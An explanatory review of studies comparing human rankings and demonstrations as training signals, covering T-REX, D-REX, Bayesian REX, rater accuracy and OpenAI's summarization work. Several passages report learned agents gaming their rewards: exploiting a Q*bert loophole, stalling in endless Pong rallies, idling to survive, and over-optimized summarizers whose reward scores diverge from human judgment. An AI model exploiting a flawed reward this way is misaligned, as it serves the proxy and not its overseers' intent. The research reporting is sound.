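To get rankings from people, the researchers had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, watch pairs of the same games and choose the better one. Six workers judged each pair, and the researchers kept the majority choice and dropped pairs without one. The workers were right between 59% and 88% of the time, and T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five games. Their accuracy on Beam Rider was 63%, which for random pairs corresponds to an r of about 0.4 in the selection model, so mediocre judges were good enough for that game. But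 accuracy alone doesn't predict success, since the workers ranked 80% of Pong pairs correctly and the agent still played worse than the best demonstration.

The workers also never saw play better than the best demonstration. The ranking premise in the argument for preferences requires raters who can rank outputs that are better than the demonstrations, but these workers ranked only the demonstrations, and the network extrapolated from their rankings to better play. So raters don't always have to recognize excellent work for their judgments to produce it, provided that excellent work has more of the same qualities that make work passable. That is plausible for knocking out bricks in Breakout, but much less obviously true of a legal argument.

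Two details make the scores hard to compare with other results. First, the published figures come from the best of three training runs, chosen by true score. In the selection model, a perfect judge choosing the best of three adds 0.85 standard deviations, and a developer without the true score could not make that choice. Second, the imitation baseline was weak. It scored below the demonstrations' average in every game, so it was failing to copy the demonstrator, and a better imitator would have narrowed the gap.

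Five further tests used demonstrations by human novices, again ranked by the true score. T-REX beat the best novice at Q\*bert, Space Invaders and Video Pinball, where it scored 20,000 against the novice's 4,210. It lost at Ms. Pac-Man and scored nothing in Montezuma's Revenge, a maze game that agents have struggled to learn without demonstrations. None of these experiments had the same people play and judge, as some studies of robot users have done, so they can't show how far people's judgment exceeds their own play.

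T-REX could also work without a judge. On three simulated robots, the researchers ranked demonstrations in the order the learning agent produced them, assuming later attempts were better. In most conditions, the results were about as good as with true rankings.

### Rankings that nobody made

D-REX, the method in Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, removes the judge altogether. It goes through four steps.

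1. Train a policy to copy a few unranked demonstrations (one for each robot task, ten for each Atari game).
2. Make the copy worse on purpose by having it take a random action some fraction of the time. For Atari the fractions were 2%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, with 20 games at each level.
3. Rank every game with less noise above every game with more.
4. Fit a reward to the rankings as in T-REX and train a new agent on it.

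The method assumes that the demonstrations are better than random play and that adding more noise makes play worse. The researchers checked this and found that performance fell almost steadily as they added noise.

They also proved a condition under which a learner is certain to beat its demonstrator. Suppose the learned reward is a weighted sum of features of the state, with weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1, and that it differs from the true reward by at most e in any state. Future rewards count for less by a factor γ per step. The learner beats the demonstrator if

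J(best) − J(demonstrator) > ε_Φ + 2e / (1 − γ)

J is the total discounted true reward that a policy collects, so the left side is how far the demonstrator falls short of the best possible policy. The term ε_Φ measures how differently the learner and the best policy behave. It is the largest difference between their discounted totals for any single feature.

The proof bounds the learner's shortfall from the best policy. The learned reward accounts for at most ε_Φ of it, because the weights add up to no more than 1. The rest comes from errors in that reward. At each step, the reward can be too high by e for the learner's behavior and too low by e for the best policy's, so the errors add at most 2e per step, or 2e/(1 − γ) over all the discounted steps. If the demonstrator's shortfall is larger than ε_Φ + 2e/(1 − γ), the learner performs better than the demonstrator.

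For example, if γ is 0.99 and the learned reward is never off by more than 0.01, the error term is 2. If ε_Φ is 1, the demonstrator has to fall short of the best policy by more than 3. If the reward can be off by 0.1, the error term alone is 20. The learner has more room to improve on a bad demonstrator, and small errors in the reward matter a lot over long tasks. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and nobody can check it without knowing the true reward. It also depends on the largest error in any state, including states far from any demonstration, where a learned reward is least reliable.

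Rankings help with e by ruling out reward functions. If the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, each correct comparison eliminates all the weights that would have ordered the pair the other way. Brown, Goo and Niekum estimate that a random comparison eliminates about half of the remaining wrong candidates, so about ten would eliminate 99.9% of the initial ones. The estimate fits the limit of one bit per comparison, but it assumes that the judge makes no mistakes.

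D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks, again counting the best of three training runs. On a running robot it scored 973, while the best demonstration scored 188. It improved on the best demonstration by an average of 39% across six Atari games, excluding Q\*bert, where it exploited a known loophole. GAIL, a different imitation method, did better than D-REX on Hopper, scoring 2,700 to its 2,072.

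These results count against the premise that demonstrations set a ceiling on performance, because D-REX was given only demonstrations and still surpassed them. They also weaken the claim that comparisons help only where people judge better than they perform, since no person compared anything. The only human judgment was that the demonstrations were better than random behavior. The gain came from the network's extrapolation and from up to 50 million frames of practice, and both are easier to get in a simulator than in most human work.

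### Poor attempts against perfect ones

In *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) compared a ranked set of bad attempts with the same number of perfect ones in 100 randomly generated worlds. Each world is a six-by-six grid with four features scattered over it. An agent moves one square at a time, and the true reward depends on the features of the squares it visits.

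One learner was given optimal demonstrations, each 20 steps long, and used Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what reward would explain the demonstrator's choices. The other was given the same number of random walks from the same starting squares, ranked by the true reward. It used Bayesian REX, a method related to T-REX that keeps a distribution of reward functions consistent with the rankings. The table shows how far each learner's policy fell short of the best possible one.

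| Number of attempts | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal demonstrations | 0.044 | 0.033 | 0.020 | 0.009 | 0.006 |
| Ranked random walks | 1.779 | 0.421 | 0.019 | 0.006 | 0.006 |

With two or five attempts, optimal demonstrations worked far better than ranked walks. With ten or more, the two did about equally well. Ranking ten walks provides at most 22 bits of information, while ten optimal demonstrations contain up to 400, since each has 20 moves with four options per move. The ranking was enough because the learner had only four weights to find.

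Because the demonstrator and the judge were both perfect here, the comparisons matched the demonstrations but did not beat them. The practical benefit of comparisons is that nobody had to do the task well. Random walks take no skill to generate, and a judge who could not find the best route might still be able to rank them.

The type of data also has to suit the learner. The inverse reinforcement learner's shortfall stayed around 3 however many ranked random walks it saw, because it treats the walks as attempts to do well. When both learners had only optimal demonstrations, Bayesian REX made its own rankings by placing the demonstrations above random walks, and it did worse. With 30 demonstrations, its shortfall was 0.034, against 0.006 for inverse reinforcement learning.

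### Where the learned reward fails

Several of these methods had trouble with Pong. T-REX learned a reward that favored long games without a clear win or loss. D-REX scored −9.5, while the best demonstration scored 14 and a policy trained to copy the demonstrator scored 8.6. Christiano and colleagues had a similar problem when they collected all their comparisons before training instead of during it. Their agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to endless identical rallies.

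One likely cause is that among weak players the better ones tend to last longer, so a reward fitted to their games can credit survival. For example, in Beam Rider, a shooting game, Bayesian REX predicted a total reward of 57.6 for the best of four partly trained agents, which averaged 2,587 points, and 102.5 for a policy that did nothing. That policy scored zero, but it stayed alive until the emulator stopped the game after almost 100,000 steps.

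Because Bayesian REX keeps many candidate rewards, the researchers could look at the pessimistic ones. The fifth-percentile predicted total was −1,557 for the idle policy and 31.5 for the best agent, so a developer who checked the spread would have had a warning. In Breakout, they fixed a similar error by adding two ranked games, one from the idle policy and one from the agent trained on the learned reward. The predicted total fell from 41 to −5 for the idle policy and rose from 98 to 607 for the trained agent, which did play well. A few judgments of the agent's current behavior corrected mistakes that the original rankings could not rule out. Christiano and colleagues' loop also provides such judgments, but it requires raters to be available throughout training.

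Failures can also come from the form of the reward model. In *Preference Transformer*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) collected real human preferences on simulated navigation, running and robot-arm tasks, and trained agents on fixed sets of recorded behavior. The usual reward model scores each moment on its own and weights all the scores equally when adding them. Their model takes earlier moments into account and gives some moments more weight, because a person watching a clip remembers what came before and reacts most to striking events.

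| Tasks | Trained on the true reward | Usual reward model | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze navigation | 59 | 20 | 49 |
| Running and hopping | 84 | 62 | 84 |
| Robot arm | 79 | 73 | 75 |

Both reward models used the same human labels, so the difference between them can't be due to the raters. In the mazes, about three-quarters of the apparent loss from relying on human judgment came from the network fitted to those labels.

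## Measurements of whether people judge better than they perform

The ranking premise is that people can correctly rank outputs that are better than their own. To test this directly, researchers would have each person do a task several times and measure the quality of the attempts. They would then show each person pairs of other people's attempts, including pairs in which both are better than that person's best. A person's judging advantage would be how far above their own level they still pick the better attempt more often than chance.

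None of the studies below does all of this. Two had the same people do a task and judge it, and the others measured judging in people whose experience differed or who used different methods.

### Steering a robot arm

In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) had 15 people teach a robot arm with demonstrations and with comparisons. The robot's hand had to get as close as possible to a target while avoiding a block and staying low. Participants gave demonstrations by steering the hand with a keyboard, after some time to practise. For each comparison, they looked at two movements of the arm and picked the one they preferred.

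Each participant used two systems, in an order the researchers varied. One learned a reward from five demonstrations by Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. The other, DemPref, made a rough estimate of the reward from one demonstration and refined it with 15 comparisons, selecting which pairs to show. The researchers then trained a policy on each learned reward in simulation, and participants watched the real arm carry out three movements under each policy in a new layout.

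Participants thought the DemPref robot did the task better and would rather use DemPref again (p < 0.05 for both). They did not rate it as significantly easier to use (p = 0.297). Several complained about the keyboard. One "had a hard time controlling the robot", and another mentioned not being "kinetically gifted". But DemPref also took about 45 seconds to generate each pair, or 11 minutes of waiting over 15 comparisons. One participant found it hard to tell what each comparison was about.

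The researchers tested five demonstrations against one demonstration plus 15 comparisons because a simulated user taught the robot about equally well with either. Real users got better results from the mix with comparisons, so they probably fell further short of the simulated user when they steered the robot than when they compared. Their advantage in judging seems to come from skill rather than lower effort, since participants did not find comparing easier.

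The evidence is limited, though. The outcomes are participants' own ratings, and the study did not report how good each person's demonstrations were. The learner trained on five demonstrations also failed in a way that bad steering may not explain. It often put too much weight on avoiding the block, and in a test layout with the block closer to the robot, the arm didn't reach for the target. More varied training layouts might have fixed that.

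DemPref also assumes that people judge movements better than they demonstrate them. If one movement scores a point higher than another, the method's default settings assume that a person will pick the better movement 2.7 times as often as the worse one in a comparison, but demonstrate it only 1.02 times as often.

A keyboard is a poor way to move a robot arm. If participants could have guided the arm by hand, their demonstrations would probably have improved while their judgment stayed the same. So how much better people judge than perform depends partly on the tools they perform with.

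Demonstrations can mislead even when people perform well. Bıyık and colleagues cite work by Basu and others (2017) suggesting that people want an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they drive themselves. A driver's demonstrations may show his habits accurately but be a bad guide to what he wants as a passenger. Comparisons would help here even though he has no trouble driving.

Comparing can also be hard. If an autonomous car asked its owner whether he prefers to merge at 24.9 or 25.1 miles per hour, he would have no idea. Bıyık and colleagues had 15 people answer comparison questions about two simulated tasks, and 12 answer them about the real arm. Some pairs came from a method that considers only the robot's uncertainty about the answer, and others from a method that also considers the person's uncertainty. Participants found the second kind easier in every task (p < 0.005). In the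 two simulated tasks, they also reported fewer pairs that they could not tell apart. As a policy's outputs become more alike during training, its raters will see more pairs that are hard to compare.

In simulations, a learner with one demonstration and ten comparisons did as well as a learner with no demonstrations and 20 to 35 comparisons, depending on the task. Adding two more demonstrations did not reliably help. On the simulated arm, it slowed learning, which the researchers attribute to the lower quality of demonstrations on that task.

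### Comparing legal work and scoring it

The psychologist L. L. Thurstone gave a mathematical account of how people compare things in his law of comparative judgment (1927). In this account, each item gives a rater an impression that varies from one occasion to the next, following a normal distribution around the item's true value. The rater prefers A whenever A gives the stronger impression. In the simplest version, the impressions vary independently and by the same amount, so that

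P(A preferred to B) = Φ((a − b) / (w√2))

Here a and b are the true values, w is the standard deviation of the impressions, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below z. If a exceeds b by w, the rater picks A 76% of the time. The Bradley–Terry formula that reward models use replaces Φ with the logistic function, which has almost the same shape.

Thurstone observed that people distinguish two things more reliably than they assign a value to one, as Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *JudgmentBench*. One plausible reason is that a marker who is strict in the morning and lenient in the afternoon scores essays inconsistently, but applies the same standard to two essays when he compares them side by side.

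Education researchers have had markers compare essays in pairs, then used a statistical model to turn their choices into a scale. According to the research that Yang and colleagues review, this method marks complex work more reliably than scoring against a list of criteria, takes less mental effort and can compare well on labor cost. They also cite Sims and others (2020), who found that novice and experienced raters of second-language writing could produce comparably reliable and valid results. That is encouraging for developers who hire non-experts. But the finding concerns experience at rating, and novice raters may write well, so it doesn't show that people judge writing better than they produce it.

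Yang and colleagues studied the same question in legal work. They recruited 51 lawyers with between 3 and 35 years of experience and gave them 30 tasks, such as revising an indemnification clause or drafting counterarguments to a brief. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, did each task three times, prompted for excellent, good and intermediate work. For each task they took on, lawyers either compared the three outputs in pairs or scored each one against a rubric, a list of points that legal experts had written for that task.

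When the lawyers compared outputs directly, they preferred the one from the higher quality level 66.9% of the time. When they used rubrics, the higher-quality output got the better score 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. A comparison took a median of 1.92 minutes, and a rubric score took 4.73 minutes. About three-quarters of the comparisons on individual criteria were ties, so the rubrics often failed to separate the outputs.

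Pooling the judgments widened the difference. About 17 lawyers compared the outputs for each task, and the ranking from their combined choices had an average correlation of 0.908 with the intended order, compared with 0.150 for rubrics. Individual lawyers agreed only moderately. Each one's choice matched the majority of the other lawyers on 66.2% of comparisons, somewhat less often than labelers agree when they compare summaries. Because lawyers usually saw different versions of the outputs, this figure measures agreement about the quality levels and may understate how often they would agree on an identical pair.

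The lawyers may have agreed largely because they preferred longer outputs. The output from the higher quality level was also the longer one in 99.3% of pairs. To separate length from quality, the researchers kept the excellent outputs and had the model rewrite the weaker ones to be longer. Twelve of the original lawyers then made 300 comparisons with the new versions. They preferred the excellent output 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3% with the original versions.

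Yang and colleagues estimate the contribution of length with a simple model. Suppose that being longer raises an output's chance of winning by L and that everything else about the excellent output raises it by Q. Then

before = 50% + Q + L
after = 50% + Q − L

Half the difference between the two rates gives L = 13.3 percentage points, which leaves Q = 7.0. So length accounts for about 66% of the original advantage over chance, though the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval of about 44% to 94%. It also isn't a pure measure of bias, because a longer legal analysis may cover more of the issues, and rewriting an output to a target length may change its quality in other ways.

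The lawyers' speed suggests the same problem. The length gaps and ratios that Yang and colleagues report imply that the three outputs for a task totaled roughly 5,000 words. At the median pace, three comparisons take about six minutes, so many lawyers were probably skimming. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the time saved may come from shortcuts such as favoring the longer output.

In the selection model, a judge who picks the better of two outputs 66.9% of the time has an r of about 0.5. With length balanced, the estimated rate is 57% and r is about 0.2. When the weaker output is the longer one, r is about −0.2. These values are rough because the conversion treats the pairs as random draws. If a policy learns to write longer outputs to please such raters, their judgments could therefore go from useful to harmful.

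*JudgmentBench* supports the claim that comparing is quicker and recovers more than scoring, at least against the rubrics it used. It does not test whether lawyers judge better than they write, because the lawyers did no writing.

### When judging takes the same skill

Contrary to the ranking premise, Kruger and Dunning (1999) argue in *Unskilled and Unaware of It* that the skills needed to do something well are often "the very same skills necessary to evaluate competence" at it, in oneself or in others. Someone who doesn't know a rule of grammar will break it when writing and miss the mistake when reading.

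"Unskilled and Unaware of It" (Kruger and Dunning, 1999) is famous for its findings on how people estimate their own ability, but a smaller experiment in it is more relevant to preference feedback because the same people performed and judged. In that experiment, 84 students took a 20-question grammar test. Several weeks later, 17 of the lowest scorers and 19 of the highest each graded five tests by other students. Their grades correlated with the true scores at an average of 0.37 for the lowest scorers and 0.66 for the highest. The lowest scorers were off by about 3.5 questions per test and the highest scorers by about 1.8.

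We would expect this if graders without an answer key compared each answer with the one they would have given. They would then misgrade an answer whenever their own was wrong, unless the answer they were grading was wrong in a different way.

The difference between the groups supports Kruger and Dunning, but the correlation of 0.37 also gives some support to the ranking premise. The lowest scorers had answered only 9.2 questions correctly on average, while the tests they graded averaged about 13. They were mostly grading work better than their own, and they still tended to give the better tests higher grades. If each had picked the test they thought was the best of their five, the selection model predicts a choice about 0.4 standard deviations above the average test, which was already about four questions better than their own.

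The experiment provides limited evidence about writing. Each question showed a sentence and asked whether to keep the underlined part or replace it with one of four alternatives, so even when students took the test, they were recognizing good grammar rather than writing it. Each question also had only five possible answers, which makes it similar to the yes-or-no questions on which Leike and colleagues expected judging to have no advantage. The samples were small, and the difference between the two correlations only just reached statistical significance.

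Another experiment suggests that the link between performing and judging is causal. Kruger and Dunning gave a random half of 140 students a short logic lesson after a logic test. They report that improving students' skill helped them recognize the limits of their ability.

Good judgment is harder to define in matters of taste. Kruger and Dunning had 65 students rate the funniness of 30 jokes and scored them on how well their ratings matched those of a panel of professional comedians. The comedians agreed with each other only moderately, and the researchers dropped one whose ratings did not correlate with the rest. The students wrote no jokes, so the experiment did not test whether they could judge better than they performed.

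Later criticism has focused on self-assessment. People's estimates of their own ability correlate only weakly with their scores, and most people think they are above average. These two facts would make the lowest scorers overestimate themselves the most, even if everyone were equally bad at self-assessment. The dispute continues. A 2020 analysis found that people misjudged their own intelligence by the same amount at every level of intelligence, but *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski* (2023) attributes that result to how the experimenters recoded participants' answers. Other researchers have replicated two of the original studies with about 4,000 people. The statistical objection does not apply in the same way to the grading experiment, where the correlations come from grades that students gave to other people, but that experiment was small.

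In *Action anticipation and motor resonance in elite basketball players*, Aglioti, Cesari and colleagues (2008) tested how well people could predict the outcome of free throws from video clips. The viewers were ten Italian professional players, ten expert watchers (five coaches and five sports journalists) who had watched a great deal of basketball without playing at the highest level, and ten students who had never played. The clips showed one professional making six shots and missing six, and the researchers stopped each clip at one of ten points. Viewers answered that the ball would go in, that it would miss or that they didn't know.

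| Group | Right | Wrong | Didn't know | Right, when they gave a prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional players | 66.7% | 3.8% | 29.5% | 95% |
| Coaches and journalists | 43.8% | 16.9% | 39.3% | 72% |
| Novices | 40.4% | 10.2% | 49.4% | 80% |

The coaches and journalists spent about as much time each week watching basketball as the players spent training, and they averaged 17 years of experience with the sport. They were still no better than novices at predicting shots. They answered more often than the novices, and more of their answers were wrong, though the difference in errors was not quite significant.

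The players' lead was largest while the ball was still in the shooter's hands, when the only clues were his body movements. In another experiment, the researchers stimulated viewers' motor cortex with magnetic pulses and measured the response in a hand muscle. The response was stronger for misses than for successful shots only in players, and only in clips that stopped as the ball left the hand. Aglioti and colleagues conclude that players predict a shot's outcome partly by drawing on their own shooting practice. Other studies have since linked practicing a movement to better predictions of its outcome.

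The results should be read with caution because each group had only ten people, all men, and the clips showed a single shooter. Every viewer saw the same 12 shots ten times at different lengths, so remembering particular shots could have helped. The watchers were also about nine years older than the players. The coaches had played basketball until about nine years earlier on average, so the study did not cleanly separate the effects of playing from those of watching.

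### Where the advantage lies

When the clips ran to the end and the ball was close to the basket, the three groups no longer differed significantly. Unlike predicting a shot, seeing that it went in takes almost no skill. The same applies to the judge in Leike and colleagues' Go example and to someone watching a simulated robot do a backflip. Because the result is visible, such tasks can be easy to judge however hard they are to perform.

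Legal work usually has no such visible result. Yang and colleagues note that even the outcome of a case is a poor measure of a brief, because a strong brief can lose on bad facts and a weak one can win when the law clearly favors its side. The rater has to infer quality from the work itself, much as a viewer has to use the shooter's body to predict whether a shot will go in. A rater's own skill at the task is likely to matter most in such cases.

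The robot arm therefore gives the best evidence that people judge more skillfully than they perform, though part of that advantage came from an awkward keyboard. The evidence that comparing is faster and more consistent comes mostly from measuring it against scoring. None of these studies timed lawyers or essay markers against people writing the same work. Two minutes is surely less than it takes to draft a legal memo, but saving time does not show that a lawyer can recognize a better memo than he could write. Consistency is also weaker evidence of good judgment when raters consistently prefer longer text.

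Summaries fall between the robot arm and the legal brief in how much easier they are to judge than to produce. A rater can catch some errors by checking a summary against the post, but deciding which details matter is much of the skill of writing one, and the rater has to do that too. Nearly every rater can also write a passable summary, so any advantage in skill is probably smaller than it was for the robot arm. The r of 0.37 for Kruger and Dunning's weakest students is the closest result here to a measured judging advantage with words. In the selection model, an r of that size is just enough to beat the demonstrators by choosing between two outputs, so even a modest judging advantage could be useful if it carried over to writing.

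## Summarization studies with human raters

The classic result in favor of preference feedback comes from summarization. OpenAI got it on its second attempt, after raters in the first rewarded something the researchers hadn't wanted.

### Raters who rewarded copying

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, on four tasks. In the two style tasks, the model had to continue a passage from a book, making the result happy in one task and vividly descriptive in the other. Labelers picked the best of four continuations and did not have to write examples for the model to copy. After 5,000 such choices, labelers preferred the trained model to the original 88% of the time on happiness and 86% on description. Training on 20,000 choices did not improve these results.

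The other two tasks were summarizing Reddit posts and news articles, with up to 60,000 labels each. The main version of the model started from the pretrained network and was never trained on the human-written reference summaries, so preference training replaced SFT instead of following it. The table shows how often labelers preferred this model to each alternative, based on the majority vote of three labelers for each text.

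| Alternative | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on the reference summaries | 97% | 80% |
| SFT, then training on 60,000 labels | 80% | 74% |
| The reference summaries themselves | 96% | 84% |
| The first three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |

Labelers preferred the model's summaries to the human-written ones 96% of the time. But they preferred the first three sentences of a post to the human summary 97% of the time, and they liked those sentences at least as much as anything the model produced. The model had learned to do something similar, copying whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news.

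Labelers had some good reason to prefer copied sentences, which are usually accurate. Ziegler and colleagues checked 30 Reddit summaries from each model and found 26 accurate ones from the copying model and 8 from the SFT model, which often swapped names or merged sentences wrongly. Labelers had instructions to penalize inaccuracy, but none to penalize copying. Accuracy doesn't explain, however, why they preferred copied sentences to summaries people had written. The researchers suspected that many labelers were mainly checking for copying, which is quick to do.

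The agreement figures gave the researchers a sign that the labelers judged summaries differently than they did. When choosing the best of four Reddit summaries, the researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time and with the labelers 46% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. In the selection model, r depends on whose criterion for quality is used. The labelers had a high r for their own criterion and a lower one for the researchers' criterion, and training optimized for the labelers' criterion. The win rates could not reveal this mismatch because the same labeling company supplied both the people who trained the model and the people who evaluated it.

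### Training the raters

Stiennon and colleagues, whose team overlapped with the first, put much of their effort into the raters. They hired labelers through a freelancing site and two labeling companies and gave them paid training. During training, labelers compared summaries and sometimes saw immediately which one the researchers had picked and why. The researchers also answered questions in a shared chat room, held office hours and dismissed the weakest performers. Before reading a post, each labeler wrote down what the two summaries seemed to say, which exposed ambiguities that readers tend to miss once they know the story.

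The posts came from a collection of about three million. After filtering, 123,169 remained, each with a summary of 24 to 48 tokens written by the person who posted it. About two-thirds concerned relationships. The labelers made 64,832 comparisons between summaries of these posts, and the researchers trained models with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters.

People usually quote this study as finding that labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Both figures come only from pairs of summaries written by the smaller SFT model, and their margins of error (2 and 4 points) are wide enough that the difference between them means little. Over the whole training set, labelers agreed with researchers about 73% of the time and with each other 72% of the time. Taking the majority of three labelers raised agreement with researchers from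 72% to 77%, as the selection model would predict if many of their errors were independent. The researchers still usually collected one label per pair so that they could cover more pairs.

When researchers discussed a comparison with each other, their agreement rose to about 95%. Some of the increase may come from researchers deferring to each other, but it suggests that much of the disagreement came from details that one of them had overlooked.

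Agreement also fell as the models improved. Two labelers agreed 71% of the time on pairs of summaries from the 6.7B SFT model, and 60% of the time (with a standard error of about 6 points) on pairs from the 6.7B model trained on feedback. If two labelers agree only because both have some sense of true quality, this drop corresponds to r falling from about 0.78 to about 0.57 in the selection model. The real values are probably lower, because shared biases also produce agreement. Some drop is expected once a policy's outputs become more alike.

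### What the feedback bought

Labelers compared each model's summaries with those written by the Reddit posters. They preferred the summaries from a supervised model with about 13 billion parameters 43% of the time, so it did slightly worse than the people it was trained to imitate. They preferred those from the 1.3B feedback model, which is about a tenth the size, 61% of the time, and those from the 6.7B feedback model about 70% of the time.

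Some of this gain came from length. The feedback models learned to write close to the upper limit of 48 tokens, and labelers tend to like longer summaries because they cover more. Stiennon and colleagues corrected for this with a logistic regression that predicts which of two summaries wins, based on which systems wrote them and the logarithm of the ratio of their lengths. Setting that logarithm to zero gives the predicted result for summaries of equal length. The correction lowered the 6.7B model's win rate to about 65%. At that size, length accounted for about a third of the gap between feedback and SFT.

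This share is smaller than the two-thirds Yang and colleagues estimated for lawyers comparing legal work, perhaps because the 48-token limit left little room for padding. As in the legal study, the correction may be too large, because longer summaries can also be better.

In a separate test, labelers scored summaries from 1 to 7 on coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The 6.7B feedback model got a 7 overall for 45% of its summaries, compared with 20% for the 6.7B SFT model and 23% for the Reddit posters. It did better on all four scales, most clearly on coverage. Scoring accuracy and coverage separately gives some protection against the failure of 2019, because labelers have to check for both. The researchers also measured copying directly, and the 6.7B feedback model copied slightly less than the 6.7B SFT model.

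### Optimizing the reward model too far

The feedback models did well partly because the researchers limited how far they optimized against the reward model. Using an earlier reward model, they trained a series of policies with weaker and weaker penalties for drifting from the SFT model, then had labelers compare the policies' summaries with the posters' own. Light optimization improved the summaries. With further optimization, labelers liked them less, even though the reward model's predicted preference kept rising. Under the strongest optimization, the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labelers' choices, which corresponds to a negative r in the selection model.

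The final 6.7B policy had a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 14 from its SFT model, so it typically gave its own summaries about a million times the probability that the SFT model gave them. With the penalty coefficient the researchers used (β = 0.05), this divergence lowered the reward by 0.7 points. The most heavily optimized policies in the series reached a divergence of about 250.

Tests of the reward models show the kind of error that a policy can exploit. Labelers made small edits to improve existing summaries, and the 6.7B reward model scored the edited version higher 83% of the time, almost as often as a second group of people preferred it (84%). When the edit made the summary shorter, the reward model favored it only 63% of the time, compared with 76% for people. On a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice, the 1.3B reward model usually gave a higher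 score to a summary with "What should I do?" added at the end, probably because most of its training posts did ask for advice. Training a policy hard against this model could have led it to end every summary with that question.

A learned reward was still a much better target than ROUGE, an automatic measure that scores a summary by how many words and phrases it shares with a reference summary. The researchers ran best-of-n with up to 2,048 summaries per post, scoring them with either ROUGE or a reward model. With ROUGE, quality peaked sooner and at a clearly lower level. ROUGE also stopped predicting labelers' choices as the models improved. It agreed with labelers on about 57% of pairs from the SFT models and about 50% of pairs from the feedback model, which is chance level.

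### News articles and the people who summarized them

The researchers then had the Reddit-trained models summarize articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail* without further training. The table gives the overall score from 1 to 7 and the average length.

| System | Score | Length in characters |
|---|---|---|
| 6.7B model, SFT on Reddit summaries | 4.41 | 127 |
| 6.7B model, feedback on Reddit summaries | 5.25 | 175 |
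| 6.7B model, SFT on news summaries | 5.40 | 300 |
| The news sites' reference summaries | 5.54 | 314 |
| T5, a larger model, SFT on news summaries | 5.92 | 316 |
| The first three sentences of the article | 6.23 | 475 |

The feedback model's summaries were nearly as good as those of a same-size model trained on thousands of news summaries, and little more than half as long. The comparisons seem to have taught it something about what matters in a text that carried over to a new kind of text. The SFT model's imitation of Reddit posters carried over less well.

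The problem from 2019 reappears in the bottom row, where the first three sentences of the article beat the reference summaries. This time, the researchers read a sample of 143 cases to find out why. In 20 cases, labelers had scored the opening sentences at least 3 points higher than the reference. In 13 of the 20, the reference left out a key point of the article, and in 10 it contained information that the article did not. The references were the bullet-point highlights that the sites print alongside their stories, often for a reader who has already seen the headline. The labelers saw only the article, and the researchers thought their judgments were reasonable.

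So the reference summaries were weak demonstrations even though news sites had published them. The highlights may have been well written, but they served a different purpose from the one the labelers were judging. A model trained to imitate them learns to leave out whatever the headline said.

### Whose skill the result measures

The same concern applies to the Reddit posts. The posters wrote for other Reddit users, unpaid and without instructions, while the labelers were paid, trained and corrected, and judged by criteria the posters had never seen. These conditions favor the judges, and the study can't show that any single person judges summaries better than they write them.

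One small part of the study suggests that the labelers were better writers than the posters. When a labeler edited a summary by a poster or an SFT model to improve it, other labelers preferred the edited version 86% of the time. Editing is easier than writing from scratch, but people who can reliably improve such summaries may well be able to write better ones. If so, the labelers could have taught the model to beat the posters without ever judging a summary that was better than they could write.

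The obvious test is to have the labelers write summaries for as many hours as they spent comparing them, then train an SFT model on what they wrote. Stiennon and colleagues say that a fair comparison would need this baseline and that it was too expensive. Their comparisons had already taken thousands of hours. (Later experiments that repeat this task with the comparisons held fixed isolate the training method, and leave open what better writers would have done for SFT.)

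### When the same people write and judge

Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, came closer to this test. They hired 31 annotators through a data-labeling company to work on the same kind of Reddit post. For each of 5,000 posts, one annotator compared two model-written summaries, critiqued a third, and wrote an ideal summary of at most 48 tokens.

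On average, a comparison took 61.5 seconds, a critique 182.5 seconds and a summary 195.5 seconds. These times come from a smaller set of posts and leave out very short and very long ones. Comparing took less than a third as long as writing a summary. Critiquing took only 7% less time than writing one, though many people expect it to be much easier.

Evaluators preferred the annotators' summaries to the Reddit posters' 72% of the time, about the same as the win rate of the best feedback model in the 2020 study. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different raters and the annotators' summaries were longer than the posters' (41 tokens against about 33). Still, it suggests that the model had reached about the level of a careful paid writer. Much of its lead over the posters' summaries may have come from how weak those summaries were.

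The 2023 study mainly aimed to test critiques as training data. A language model read the post, its first summary and the annotator's critique, then wrote five refinements of the summary. A model then chose the refinement that best answered the critique, and the researchers used the chosen refinements as demonstrations for SFT on GPT-3 (175 billion parameters).

A year earlier, *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2022) had reported a stronger result. A model trained on the refinements from only 100 critiques won 51% of comparisons against the Reddit posters' summaries. But two of the researchers wrote the critiques, another judged the summaries, and the test covered only 100 posts, with a standard error of 5 points. The study also had no comparison with a model trained on human-written summaries. When hired annotators wrote the critiques for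 the larger study, 100 critiques were no longer enough to beat an off-the-shelf model.

With 5,000 critiques, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on refinements produced summaries that beat the annotators' own 31.3% of the time, compared with 28.9% for SFT on the annotators' summaries. The difference is about one standard error. In a second evaluation, the rates were 36.0% and 35.4%. The comparison is best read as a tie, though the paper presents it as a win for refinements.

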